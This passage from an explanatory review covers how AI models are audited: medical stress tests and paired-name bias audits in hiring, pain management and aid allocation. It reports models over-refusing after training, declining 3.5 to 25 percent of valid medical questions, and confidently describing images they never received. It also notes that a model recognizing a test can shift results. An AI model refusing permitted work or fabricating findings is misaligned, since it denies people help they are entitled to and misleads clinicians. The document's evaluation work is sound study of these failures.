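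The seven models performed similarly on plain cases. Five of them identified the most urgent problem in 39 of 40 cases, and chance could explain the differences among all seven (p = 0.12). Their results diverged on noisy cases, where a score for extracting the relevant facts ranged from 0.64, for a small model with extra medical training, to 4.98, for GPT-5. That range is hard to interpret. The published formula multiplies two proportions, each at most 1, and divides by the logarithm of the answer's length. Under that formula, an answer of 99 tokens (words or parts of words) could score at most 0.5, so the reported values must come from some other formula or scale.

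The study's other main measure is easier to check. The perturbation flip rate is the share of a model's correct answers that become wrong under stress:

perturbation flip rate = (cases right when plain but wrong under stress) / (cases right when plain)

In one contradiction case, a patient denies drinking although blood tests point to liver damage from alcohol. GPT-5 judged 33 of the 40 plain cases in this set correctly. It got 9 of those 33 wrong under stress, so its flip rate is 9/33, or 0.27. The table gives results for all seven models.

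| Model | Right when plain (of 40) | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Right under stress (of 40) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 | 9 | 5 | 29 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek | 34 | 2 | 6 | 38 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39 | 4 | 0 | 35 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-Max | 40 | 6 | 0 | 34 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-32B, compressed | 38 | 2 | 1 | 37 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33 | 9 | 2 | 26 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-8B, medical training | 28 | 14 | 6 | 20 | 0.50 |

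The flip rate leaves out answers that changed from wrong to right under stress. GPT-5 had five of these and nine changes from right to wrong, so its total fell by only four. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 42 percent of the time. Qwen3-Max had roughly half GPT-5's flip rate, but its total fell by six. DeepSeek did better on the stressed cases than on the plain ones. The models' scores also differed before stress was applied.

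*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between changed answers and lost accuracy. Two small models each changed about 19.5 percent of their answers when the prompts changed, but one lost 6 points of accuracy and the other 8. A hospital needs the accuracy figures to estimate how many patients would get a wrong answer, but the share of changed answers matters more for judging whether one patient's answer depends on how she describes her case.

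The compressed model got 37 of the 40 stressed contradiction cases right, so it retained most of its ability on this test. This counts against Shen and colleagues' argument that its low flip rate is misleading because the model extracts too little information for its answers to change.

A flip rate also needs a control, since a model may answer the same case differently on a second run. The researchers relied on a temperature of 0, which should remove most of that randomness. But OpenAI's interface doesn't support that setting for GPT-5, according to *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), so some of GPT-5's nine flips may be ordinary variation between runs.

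### Whether newer models still fail

Models released after GPT-5 still describe images they were not given. Asadi and colleagues asked several leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 open-ended questions about absent images. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60 percent of the time. In a separate experiment, the team trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. It outscored every leading model on the benchmark and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average, so a high score on this benchmark is not evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

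When text and image conflict, models tend to follow the text. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, paired chest X-rays with clinical text from patients who had the opposite diagnosis. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83 to 18 percent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83 to 17. When the researchers swapped the X-ray and kept the text, the answers hardly changed. Irrelevant text had much less effect, with five unrelated old reports lowering GPT-5's accuracy from 86 to 84 percent. Reliance on images also varies between models. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025), wrong images lowered four models' accuracy by between 2.4 and 27.9 percentage points on 60 Italian clinical questions.

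The order of the material still affects some newer models, but less. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans from 90 patients, each with one of two types of tumor. Reversing the order of the images, or of the two diagnoses in the prompt, changed GPT-5.4's answer for 6 to 14 percent of patients. Swapping the two diagnoses changed up to 68 percent of answers from MedGemma, a model adapted for medicine. The researchers then removed every image that showed the tumor and let the models answer "unsure". In the worst case, a model still named a tumor type for 76 percent of patients.

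Training can reduce this behavior, but it can also make models refuse valid questions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes small general-purpose models that, after such training, answered only 0.4 percent of questions about blank images but refused between 3.5 and 25 percent of valid questions. The refusal rate depended on the random seed, which is another example of underspecification.

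None of these image studies includes a model newer than GPT-5.4. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models of late 2026 in a different way, using 333 simulated consultations written by clinicians, in which the model questions a patient, orders tests and records a diagnosis. To pass a consultation, a model must cover every required question and action, typically four questions and five actions, so a single omission means failure. Claude Opus 5.5 diagnosed 90.7 percent of cases correctly but passed only 28.8 percent of consultations, and GPT-6 Astra diagnosed 87.4 percent correctly and passed 24.3 percent. Many of these failures might do no harm, but an auditor who checked only the diagnoses would miss them.

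Fang and colleagues also compared models' diagnostic accuracy in interviews with their accuracy when given all the patient's details at once. DeepSeek-V4 Pro was 34.5 points less accurate in interviews, while GPT-5.4 was 12.9 points more accurate. A buyer can't assume that a model will score the same in conversation as on written cases, or even predict whether it will score higher or lower.

### From a failed test to a harmed patient

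A failure hurts someone only if the situation arises in practice, the model gets it wrong, somebody acts on the answer, and the action does damage. For a system that handles N cases a year, the expected number of injuries from one kind of failure is:

N × P(situation) × P(wrong | situation) × P(acted on | wrong) × P(injury | acted on)

A stress test estimates only P(wrong | situation), the probability that a model errs in a given situation. The harm also depends on how often the situation arises and what happens after the error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital sends 100,000 scans a year to a model and 1 in 1,000 fails to upload. If the model describes 60 of the 100 missing scans anyway, the hospital gets 60 false reports. If radiologists catch 95 percent of them, three get through, and if one in three of those leads to harmful treatment, one patient is hurt. Without the radiologists,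 20 would be. Harm could plausibly occur this way. Asadi and colleagues warn specifically about failed uploads, and they found that when Gemini 3 Pro gave diagnoses for absent images, it reported diseases more often than normal findings.

Consumer products give medical advice directly to users, without a clinician checking it first. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested a service that OpenAI had launched in January 2026. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, the service advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. The 64 responses came from only four case descriptions, two of asthma attacks and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. In 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke, the service never made this mistake.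 The 52 percent failure rate therefore applies to two conditions and is weak evidence about emergencies in general.

Another result from the same study is more troubling because the two versions of the case differed so little. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses about a patient with suicidal thoughts, but in none after the researchers added normal laboratory results to the case.

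P(wrong | situation) depends on how the tester asks. Ramaswamy and colleagues made the service choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same four emergency cases to six other models. The models recommended too little urgency in 17 percent of responses in the original format, 21 percent when they answered a patient-style message with a letter, and 50 percent when they answered that same message in their own words. Every free-text failure was advice to get care the same day, which the scoring placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. An auditor should therefore use the format that real users will see, and have clinicians judge whether the advice is safe.

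*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten physicians and five older models judged original and rewritten cases. On the originals, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians (91.7 against 90.5 percent), but it lost 10 points when the patient's language became more colorful. The researchers then kept only the cases in which most physicians gave the same advice for both versions. On these cases, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points on average across the rewrites, while the physicians gained 0.8. This selection favors the physicians because it drops the cases where their majority view changed, but it also makes it less likely that the rewriting had altered the medical facts.

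Gourabathina and colleagues did not study physicians working with a model, so their results cannot be used to estimate P(acted on | wrong), the probability that a physician acts on a model's answer when it is wrong. A trial could measure this by giving physicians the altered cases, showing the model's answers to a randomly chosen half of the physicians, and comparing how often each group makes the wrong decision.

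## Paired-case audits: changing one attribute and comparing the decisions

A paired-case audit is a contrastive test that changes a protected attribute. The auditor submits the same case twice, for example under a man's name and under a woman's, and compares the decisions. Researchers call this a correspondence audit when the cases are fictitious applications. Social scientists and government agencies used such audits on employers and landlords for decades before anyone tried them on AI.

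### From mailed résumés to language models

If Black applicants get fewer callbacks than White applicants with similar records, the cause may be something the employers saw and the researchers didn't. Some early studies got around this by sending matched pairs of people to job interviews. Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), describe the weaknesses of that approach. Even after days of training, two people differ in ways an interviewer might notice. They also know what the study is about. And because they are expensive, studies use few pairs, so one badly matched pair can decide the result.

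Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés instead of people. They took real résumés from two job sites, changed the schools and employers, and sorted them into higher and lower quality. They then answered more than 1,300 newspaper ads in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 résumés. Most ads got two résumés of each quality, one of which was randomly assigned a Black-sounding name. The names came from Massachusetts birth records, and 30 people in public places in Chicago judged the likely race of someone with each name. The researchers dropped names such as Jerome, which was distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not identify as Black.

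Résumés with White-sounding names got about one callback for every 10 sent, compared with about one for every 15 with Black-sounding names. A White-sounding name increased callbacks by as much as eight more years of experience did.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The average gap between men and women was not significant, but its standard deviation between companies was 2.7 points because some favored men and others favored women. Averaging over many employers or AI models can therefore hide discrimination by individual ones.

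An employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice. Researchers running field experiments therefore send each employer different résumés and assign the names at random, so that the other differences tend to average out. A language model that receives each file in a separate request cannot compare it with the last one, so an auditor can submit files that are identical except for the name.

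Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used this approach across 70 kinds of decision in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, and found bias in favor of minorities. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) found the opposite in *What's in a Name?*. They asked GPT-4 for advice about named people, such as what salary to offer or what to pay for a bicycle. They ran each combination of 42 prompts and 40 names 100 times, for 168,000 answers. The answers were least favorable for names associated with Black women. Most of the differences disappeared when the prompt included a relevant number, such as the person's previous salary.

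### Building the pairs

Gaebler and colleagues, for example, began their audit of teaching applications with 801 real applications as base cases. Real files have the advantage of containing the mix of strengths and weaknesses a screener would meet.

Base cases must also require the system to make a judgment. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) first wrote cases that included the patient's own pain rating. Two of their four models repeated that number every time, and the other two did so in 83 and 61 percent of responses. The researchers removed the ratings because copied numbers couldn't reveal bias in the models' judgments. Base cases should also include unsuitable candidates, according to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by staff of the recruitment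 company ManpowerGroup. A screener can discriminate by advancing an unqualified person as well as by rejecting a qualified one.

Gaebler and colleagues signaled race and sex by changing names, titles and pronouns. For each combination of race and sex, they used a statistical model to pick the 20 full names from North Carolina voter records that most strongly indicated the group. They also removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband, and gave every applicant a degree from one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random.

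They then asked each model to state the applicant's race and sex. In most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90 percent of the time, and the exceptions came mainly from weaker models that gave no usable answer. Without this check, an audit could find no gap simply because the model didn't detect the signal. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) reports a similar check on résumés for six racial and ethnic groups. Four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions correctly at least 98.5 percent of the time, but the White versions only 8 percent of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. A comparison with "White" applicants in that study is therefore closer to a comparison with applicants of unstated race.

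Gaebler and colleagues created eight versions of each of 801 applications, one for each identity, and ran the resulting 6,408 files through eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. They grouped the versions of each application together in their analysis because those versions are not independent of one another. As described earlier, the models gave women and minority candidates moderately higher ratings. The racial gaps were smaller for Mistral's two models, and the pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 when the researchers told it to follow the EEOC's guidelines.

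Unlike the impact ratios from the original applications, this result can separate favoritism from differences in qualifications, because the women and the men in the synthetic files have the same 801 work histories. Any gap between the two groups must come from the altered names, titles and pronouns.

### Pairs that agree and pairs that disagree

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 applications to a screener, each once under a man's name and once under a woman's. The results, which are invented, look like this:

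| | Woman's version selected | Woman's version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Man's version selected | 460 | 40 |
| Man's version rejected | 20 | 480 |

In 940 pairs the name made no difference. All the information about bias is in the other 60, of which 40 favored the man and 20 the woman. If the name had no systematic effect, these should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split. With b for the pairs that favor one group and c for those that favor the other, it is:

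χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here that comes to 19²/60, or about 6.0. If names had no effect, chance would produce a value at least this large in about 1.4 percent of audits.

An analyst who ignores the pairing sees only that the screener selected 500 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women. The gap is 2 percentage points, and its standard error is √(0.50 × 0.50/1,000 + 0.48 × 0.52/1,000), or 2.2 points, so the analyst would conclude that the gap could easily be due to chance. With the pairing, the standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, where n is the number of pairs, which comes to 0.8 points. Without pairing, the auditor would need more than eight times as many applications to get the same precision. Most of the variation in decisions comes from the difference between strong and weak applicants, and comparing each applicant with a copy that differs only in gender removes it.

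Rerunning the same cases can also make an audit seem more precise than it is. Young and Matthews ran six cases five times under each identity, which gave 30 pairs for each comparison but still only six independent cases. If identity has no effect, the difference in each case is equally likely to go in either direction, so there are 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns. In two of them, all six differences go in the same direction, which has a probability of 2/64, or 0.031. This is the smallest p-value the test can give with six cases, however many times the auditor reruns them. Young and Matthews made seven comparisons for each model and outcome, and a p-value of 0.031 is not significant after correcting for that number. They needed more cases, and added 50 in a second study.

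A paired audit needs identical reruns as a control, as do the flip rates in medical stress tests. Auditors call the rate at which answers change between identical reruns the noise floor. Gemma 3, a small model from Google, changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.9 percent of identical reruns, and in 19.3 percent when the patient's stated race or sex also changed. Reporting only the second number would make random variation look like discrimination.

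### Hiring audits of 2026

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles for 6,006 real entry-level jobs. The profiles in each pair differed only in whether the name sounded Black or White. The model answered yes or no to offering each applicant a phone interview. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Released | Only the White name got a yes | Only the Black name got a yes | Gap (points) |
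|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | 2.12 for White names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | 0.61 for Black names |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01 for Black names |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 985 | 1,234 | 1.04 for Black names |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | 0.14, within chance |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | 1.60 for Black names |

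None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favored White names. Nine favored Black names, and seven of those results remain significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while most later models favored women, by as much as 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku).

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. There is good evidence that recent models rarely favor White or male applicants on this task, but the evidence about the earlier generation comes from a single model. Gaebler and colleagues found that a GPT-3.5 model favored women and minorities when it rated teachers, so the task or the exact model version must matter as well.

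GPT-5.4-mini had almost no average gap, yet it gave different answers in 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,396. Either particular names helped some applicants and hurt others, or the model's answers vary from run to run. Gao and colleagues treat answers at a temperature of 0 as fixed, but Keita and colleagues point out that this setting doesn't guarantee identical outputs.

Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in the role of a regular recruiter and of a senior expert. In all ten combinations, the male versions got higher estimates, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent. As a regular recruiter, GPT-4o-mini put the men's salaries $899 higher on average, although it had favored women for interviews by 1.85 points in the audit by Gao and colleagues.

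*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) is the audit with the most recent models. It scored 572 résumés from 0 to 100 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol and two "decision models", which choose among fixed answers without writing text. Neither OpenAI model's scores differed significantly by sex, ethnicity or region of origin. Scores from JEV, one of the decision models, did differ significantly, but the largest difference was 0.37 points.

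These results don't establish that JEV is more biased than the OpenAI models. JEV's scores hardly change between runs, so even a tiny effect stands out, whereas Luna's vary about eight times as much. On average, a single run of Luna left out 30 percent of the applicants who belonged on its top-five shortlists according to their average scores over seven runs. For Sol the figure was 18 percent. An applicant near the cutoff has more to fear from an unlucky run than from any name effect this audit detected. (Consistency isn't a virtue by itself, either. Laya, the other decision model, gave identical scores every time, but they were barely better than chance at identifying suitable candidates.)

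The audit by Yashwant and colleagues covered sex, age, place of residence, language and disability, with 100 base candidates. For every variant, the changes in scores and shortlists stayed within the limits they had set. Two measures of the ranking gave borderline results. One was for the neutral baseline, which contained no protected attribute, so that result can't be a sign of discrimination. It shows how easily a report with 90 separate checks can produce such a warning.

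Most of these gaps are small next to the one Bertrand and Mullainathan found, but they can still matter where one model screens applicants for many employers and people defer to it. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that 528 participants in a screening experiment followed a moderately biased AI's recommendations up to 90 percent of the time.

### Pain management

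In the United States, Black and other minority patients receive less treatment for pain than White patients. A language model that learned from medical text could reproduce this disparity. Young and Matthews tested 17 models, some in several configurations, on six cases of their own and 50 published ones. They gave each patient one of eight combinations of race and sex, stated outright or implied by a name, and compared the results for each combination with those for a White man in the same case.

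Of 1,386 comparisons, none was significant after a correction for the whole study. Six were significant under a weaker correction, applied separately to each configuration and outcome, and all six favored Black patients. In four of them, pain ratings were about 0.15 points higher for Black patients on a scale of 0 to 10. The other two differences were larger. With its reasoning mode on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men and Black women about 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

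The choice of model made far more difference. Gemma 3 recommended the high opioid dose for the White male patient in 6 percent of responses, and Llama 3.2 did so in 93 percent. When the researchers ran the same Gemma model through an outside provider instead of on their own computer, it recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often. The provider used higher numerical precision and different software, so the cause is unclear. A hospital that audits one installation of a model can't assume that another will behave the same.

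### What a name carries

An auditor who changes a name wants to change only the race or sex it suggests, but names also suggest age, income, education and citizenship. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for an effect of social class by looking up the average education of mothers who had given their children each name, and found little relationship with callbacks. This is some evidence that social class didn't explain their results, but auditors can't assume the same for other names or for language models.

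Sometimes a single name produces an apparent bias. Gemma 3 appeared to rate pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men, for whom Young and Matthews had used two names, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.010 higher than Todd Walsh's. Auditors who used Greg Baker as their only White man would have reported a bias against White men that was probably due to that one name. The researchers didn't test this formally, and the differences are tiny, but using several names per group is an easy way to guard against this error.

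Name lists vary widely in size and origin. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight groups, from lists that earlier researchers had validated with voter and mortgage records. Ul Haq and colleagues used two names per group for each résumé, drawn from lists written by GPT-6 Luna, one of the models under audit.

Salinas and colleagues accept that their audit measures the effect of names, not race. They argue that it is therefore evidence of disparate impact rather than disparate treatment under US law, although they note that some legal scholars disagree. The distinction between names and race may not matter much to an applicant. If a screener marks down everyone called Lakisha, those applicants lose interviews whether the model associates the name with race or with income. But the distinction matters when someone generalizes from the audit, because many Black applicants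 have names that don't signal race, and an audit of distinctive names doesn't measure how the screener treats them.

### Whether all else is equal

The versions also have to match in everything except the signal. Keita and colleagues deliberately changed more than the name, using words such as "understanding" and "people manager" in the female versions and "technical" and "technical lead" in the male versions. People often describe women and men in these ways, so the versions were realistic, but an employer might reasonably care whether someone has led a technical team.

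To separate the effect of the name line from that of the wording, the researchers also made crossed versions of 300 of the résumés, with a man's name line on the female wording and a woman's on the male wording. Suppose the all-female version gets an estimate of $60,000, the man's name line adds $400, and the male wording adds $600. The all-male version then gets $61,000, and the name line accounts for 40 percent of the $1,000 gap.

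In the experiment, the male wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The name line, which included a title and pronouns, had a detectable effect in only four of the eight, where it accounted for a third to three-fifths of the gap. The salary gaps of up to 2.82 percent therefore overstate how much these models respond to the applicant's apparent sex alone.

This problem can also arise by accident. Auditors increasingly use language models to write the test résumés, and Yashwant and colleagues warn that a model changing the demographic detail may also change how qualified the candidate seems. Their remedy is to write a neutral résumé first and insert the detail in a separate step. Keita and colleagues used a program to compare the versions word by word, which is a stronger safeguard because it doesn't rely on the writing model to follow instructions.

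### When an audit finds no difference

A result that isn't statistically significant may mean that there is no bias or that the audit was too small to find it. An equivalence test can separate these cases because it requires evidence of equal treatment instead of assuming it, as in the hospital example. The auditor concludes that two groups are treated equally only if the whole confidence interval for the difference between them lies inside the tolerated margin.

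Young and Matthews set the margin for pain ratings at one point, half the change doctors regard as clinically important. Every difference in ratings passed. They called this margin generous, but on the 50 published cases, 237 of 238 differences also passed with a margin of a quarter of a point. The results for opioid decisions were less conclusive. In the first study, which had only six cases, the data couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, so a hospital would be wrong to read that result as evidence of equal treatment.

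An audit can also miss bias if its questions are too easy. In the second study, more than half of the configurations offered an opioid to the White man in at least 95 percent of responses. When a model offers the drug to almost everyone, it is hard to tell how it would treat patients in closer cases. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes for 91 percent of applicants, so it is hard to know how large its name gap would be at an employer that interviews one in ten.

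Even a precise null result applies only to the task that produced it, because prompt realism, question format and a model's ability to recognize a test can all change the outcome.

### Tools that never see the name

A screener that deletes names will pass any audit that changes only names, because both versions of each application become identical. The earlier rule that used only work records would also pass, even though it selected 60 men and 30 women. An auditor could find the cause of that gap by submitting each file twice, once with a long work record and once with a short one, but would first have to suspect the work record.

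Removing more information doesn't necessarily solve the problem, as the teaching applications showed. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) tried a stronger correction on census records, using high income as a proxy for selection. Barach set each person's sex, race and age group to those of the advantaged group, rescored the record, and corrected the decisions that changed. The impact ratio rose substantially but stayed below four-fifths, because the groups still differed in inputs treated as merit, such as education and weekly working hours.

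## How the design of a paired audit changes its result

Published paired audits of language models disagree about which groups the models favor. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits. Two found that models favored women or minority groups, four found the opposite, and two found some of each. Audits with opposite findings both included OpenAI's GPT-3.5. One team found both results in the same two models, which preferred female names when choosing among job candidates but proposed lower salaries for women when considering candidates one at a time.

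Changes in the models explain part of this. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, only the model from 2023 favored White names. But the conflicting results for GPT-3.5 suggest that the audits also contribute. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, 2026) reports a similar problem with question-and-answer tests of fairness. Choices about prompt construction that were unrelated to fairness caused most of the variation in scores and could reverse the conclusion.

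### Adding realistic detail

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with the plain prompts from earlier audits. They took more than 100 real résumés of information technology workers, varied the names and pronouns, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. Averaged over the four instructions, the racial gaps in interview rates were 2 percentage points or less.

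The researchers then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Some prompts also said that only the top 10 percent of candidates should get interviews. Despite the same instructions against bias, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, consistently favoring Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's culture description made little difference. The effect varied in size by model. With Meta's details, the racial gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 12, while Gemma 2's reached only 2.

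The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over the four instructions, show how sensitive the gap was to the prompt:

| Prompt | Candidates accepted | Gap in favor of Black candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, yes or no | 80% | 0.5 points |
| Meta's details, yes or no | 49% | 8.4 points |
| Meta's details, brief reasoning first | 87% | 0.1 points |
| Meta's details, brief reasoning first, top 10 percent only | 47% | 7.4 points |

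The gap was large when the model accepted about half the candidates and close to zero when it accepted most of them. This could be a ceiling effect, as in the pain study, where many models offered an opioid to almost every patient.

But a ceiling can't explain the whole pattern. Suppose candidates' underlying scores follow a bell curve and a Black name raises every score by the same amount. A shift that produces a gap of 8.4 points at 49 percent acceptance would still produce a gap of almost 6 points at 80 percent and more than 4 at 87 percent. The actual gaps were far smaller, so the prompt must also have changed how much weight the model gave the name.

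Other realistic details can shift the bias in the opposite direction. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, six small models gave women lower recommendation scores when postings had achievement-oriented titles and words such as "competitive". The same models gave non-White candidates lower scores when postings asked for qualities such as "seamless cultural fit". An auditor therefore can't assume that realism will shift a result in a known direction.

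### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Lukk tested whether the format of the question was the cause. The study gave 14 models 600 short appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, in three formats. The models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, or divided $10,000 among them.

In individual ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In rankings, Asian claimants placed an average of 0.067 positions behind White ones, or one place lost in every 15 rankings. The ranking differences for Black and Hispanic claimants were small enough to be due to chance. The format therefore reversed the result for Asian claimants, but both effects were tiny. This reversal can't explain most of the earlier disagreement, because all six audits that reported a single direction had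 models judge candidates one at a time.

The money task tested the effect of disguising the audit. A transparent bundle repeats the same appeal under different names. In a disguised bundle, each claimant has a different story, and the auditor rotates the names so that every race appears with every story equally often. No single prompt looks like a test, but the auditor can calculate the effect of the names across the bundles.

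With transparent bundles, the typical model gave every claimant the same amount every time. With disguised bundles, equal splits became rare when race varied, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Lukk concludes that transparent audits understate bias.

Some of that increase may be noise. The averages use the absolute size of each model's gap, so random errors can't cancel out. For example, if each model's estimate had a standard error of $150, the average gap would be about $120 even with no bias. Equal splitting removes this noise from the transparent bundles. An auditor can measure it in the disguised bundles by running placebo bundles, in which all the names come from the same group, and comparing arbitrary subsets of those names.

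### A large audit with no significant gaps

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, included such placebos when they tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They attached 40 names to each of 12 synthetic profiles per domain and sent 40,726 requests to five models. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four applications with ties allowed. The main test, chosen before data collection, was whether the result for Black names in hiring would reverse between rating and ranking.

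It did not. They also planned 36 comparisons across three domains, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants), and none was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the yes-or-no hiring task, the racial gap was 0.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval of less than 1 point.

Black names received slightly higher ratings, by 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 points in lending. The lending gap is about three standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.003. That would be significant in a study with one comparison, but as the only finding among 36 comparisons, it would need a p-value of about 0.0014. These results are compatible with a small advantage for Black names, about half as large as Lukk's.

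#### How much the audit could have missed

A planted control helps to show whether an audit could have found a bias. The auditor introduces a gap of known size and checks whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted gaps in the triage rankings. The analysis estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, both clearly above zero. It estimated gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but the margins of error were too wide to distinguish these estimates from zero. The analysis could therefore find large gaps, but not gaps as small as those Lukk reported.

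The control also tests only part of the audit. Because the researchers planted the gaps in the rankings, it can't show whether the models associated the names with race, which Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure. An auditor could test this by telling a copy of the screener to mark down one group and checking that the audit detects it.

Equivalence tests like those in the pain study give stronger evidence for small gaps. Vohra and Ravikiran set their margins at the gaps Lukk had published, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. Their original hiring rankings were too imprecise to pass. After seeing that result, they collected four times as many additional rankings, which brought the estimate to 0.008 positions with a standard error of 0.027. The 90 percent confidence interval is 0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027, or −0.036 to 0.052, which fits inside ±0.067.

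With that margin, even an estimate of exactly zero passes only if the standard error is below 0.067/1.645, or about 0.041. The rankings in lending and triage were less precise than that:

| Result for Black names | Hiring | Lending | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating gap, in points | +0.047 | +0.045 | +0.003 |
| Rules out a rating gap of 0.090? | Yes, narrowly | Yes | Yes |
| Standard error of the ranking gap, in positions | 0.027 | 0.047 | 0.083 |
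| Rules out a ranking gap of 0.067? | Yes | No | No |

The hiring result is firm in both formats, although the ranking part depends on data the researchers decided to collect later. In lending and triage, only the rating results are firm, and the researchers could have missed a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's. These margins are useful for comparison with another study, but they don't establish how large a gap would be acceptable for an employer or a hospital.

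#### List position and a false alarm

The order of the applications mattered about as much as any demographic difference. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions, or about one place in every nine rankings. That is roughly twice the largest demographic effect, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. An employer can shuffle the list so that the advantage doesn't always go to the same applicants, such as those whose surnames begin with A in an alphabetical list.

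The researchers also came close to reporting a bias that didn't exist. When they reworded the instructions for the hiring ratings, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 under one new wording, and those with White names averaged 3.43. The gap came from a flaw in the assignment schedule, not from the wording. Each application received only some of the names, and Black names had gone to weaker applications more often. The researchers could detect this only by comparing the underlying applications. When they reassigned the names so that every application got the same number from each group, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for White names.

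### What could reconcile the two hiring results

Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 points in hiring, while Vohra and Ravikiran found almost none. The studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Karvonen and Marks | Vohra and Ravikiran |
|---|---|---|
| Models | From 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o | From 2026, such as GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Applications | More than 100 real résumés | 12 synthetic profiles |
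| Signal of race and sex | Names and pronouns | Names |
| Prompts | Plain, then with company details or strict selection | Plain |
| Racial gap in yes-or-no answers | Up to 2 points on plain prompts, up to 12 with details | 0.2 points |

The two studies roughly agree on plain prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran described each case only as "an application under review", with no employer, job posting or limit on the number of interviews, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that realistic details produce gaps. However, naming an employer may not be enough to produce a large gap. Gao and colleagues gave their models the real company, job title and location, and found racial gaps of no more than about 3 points.

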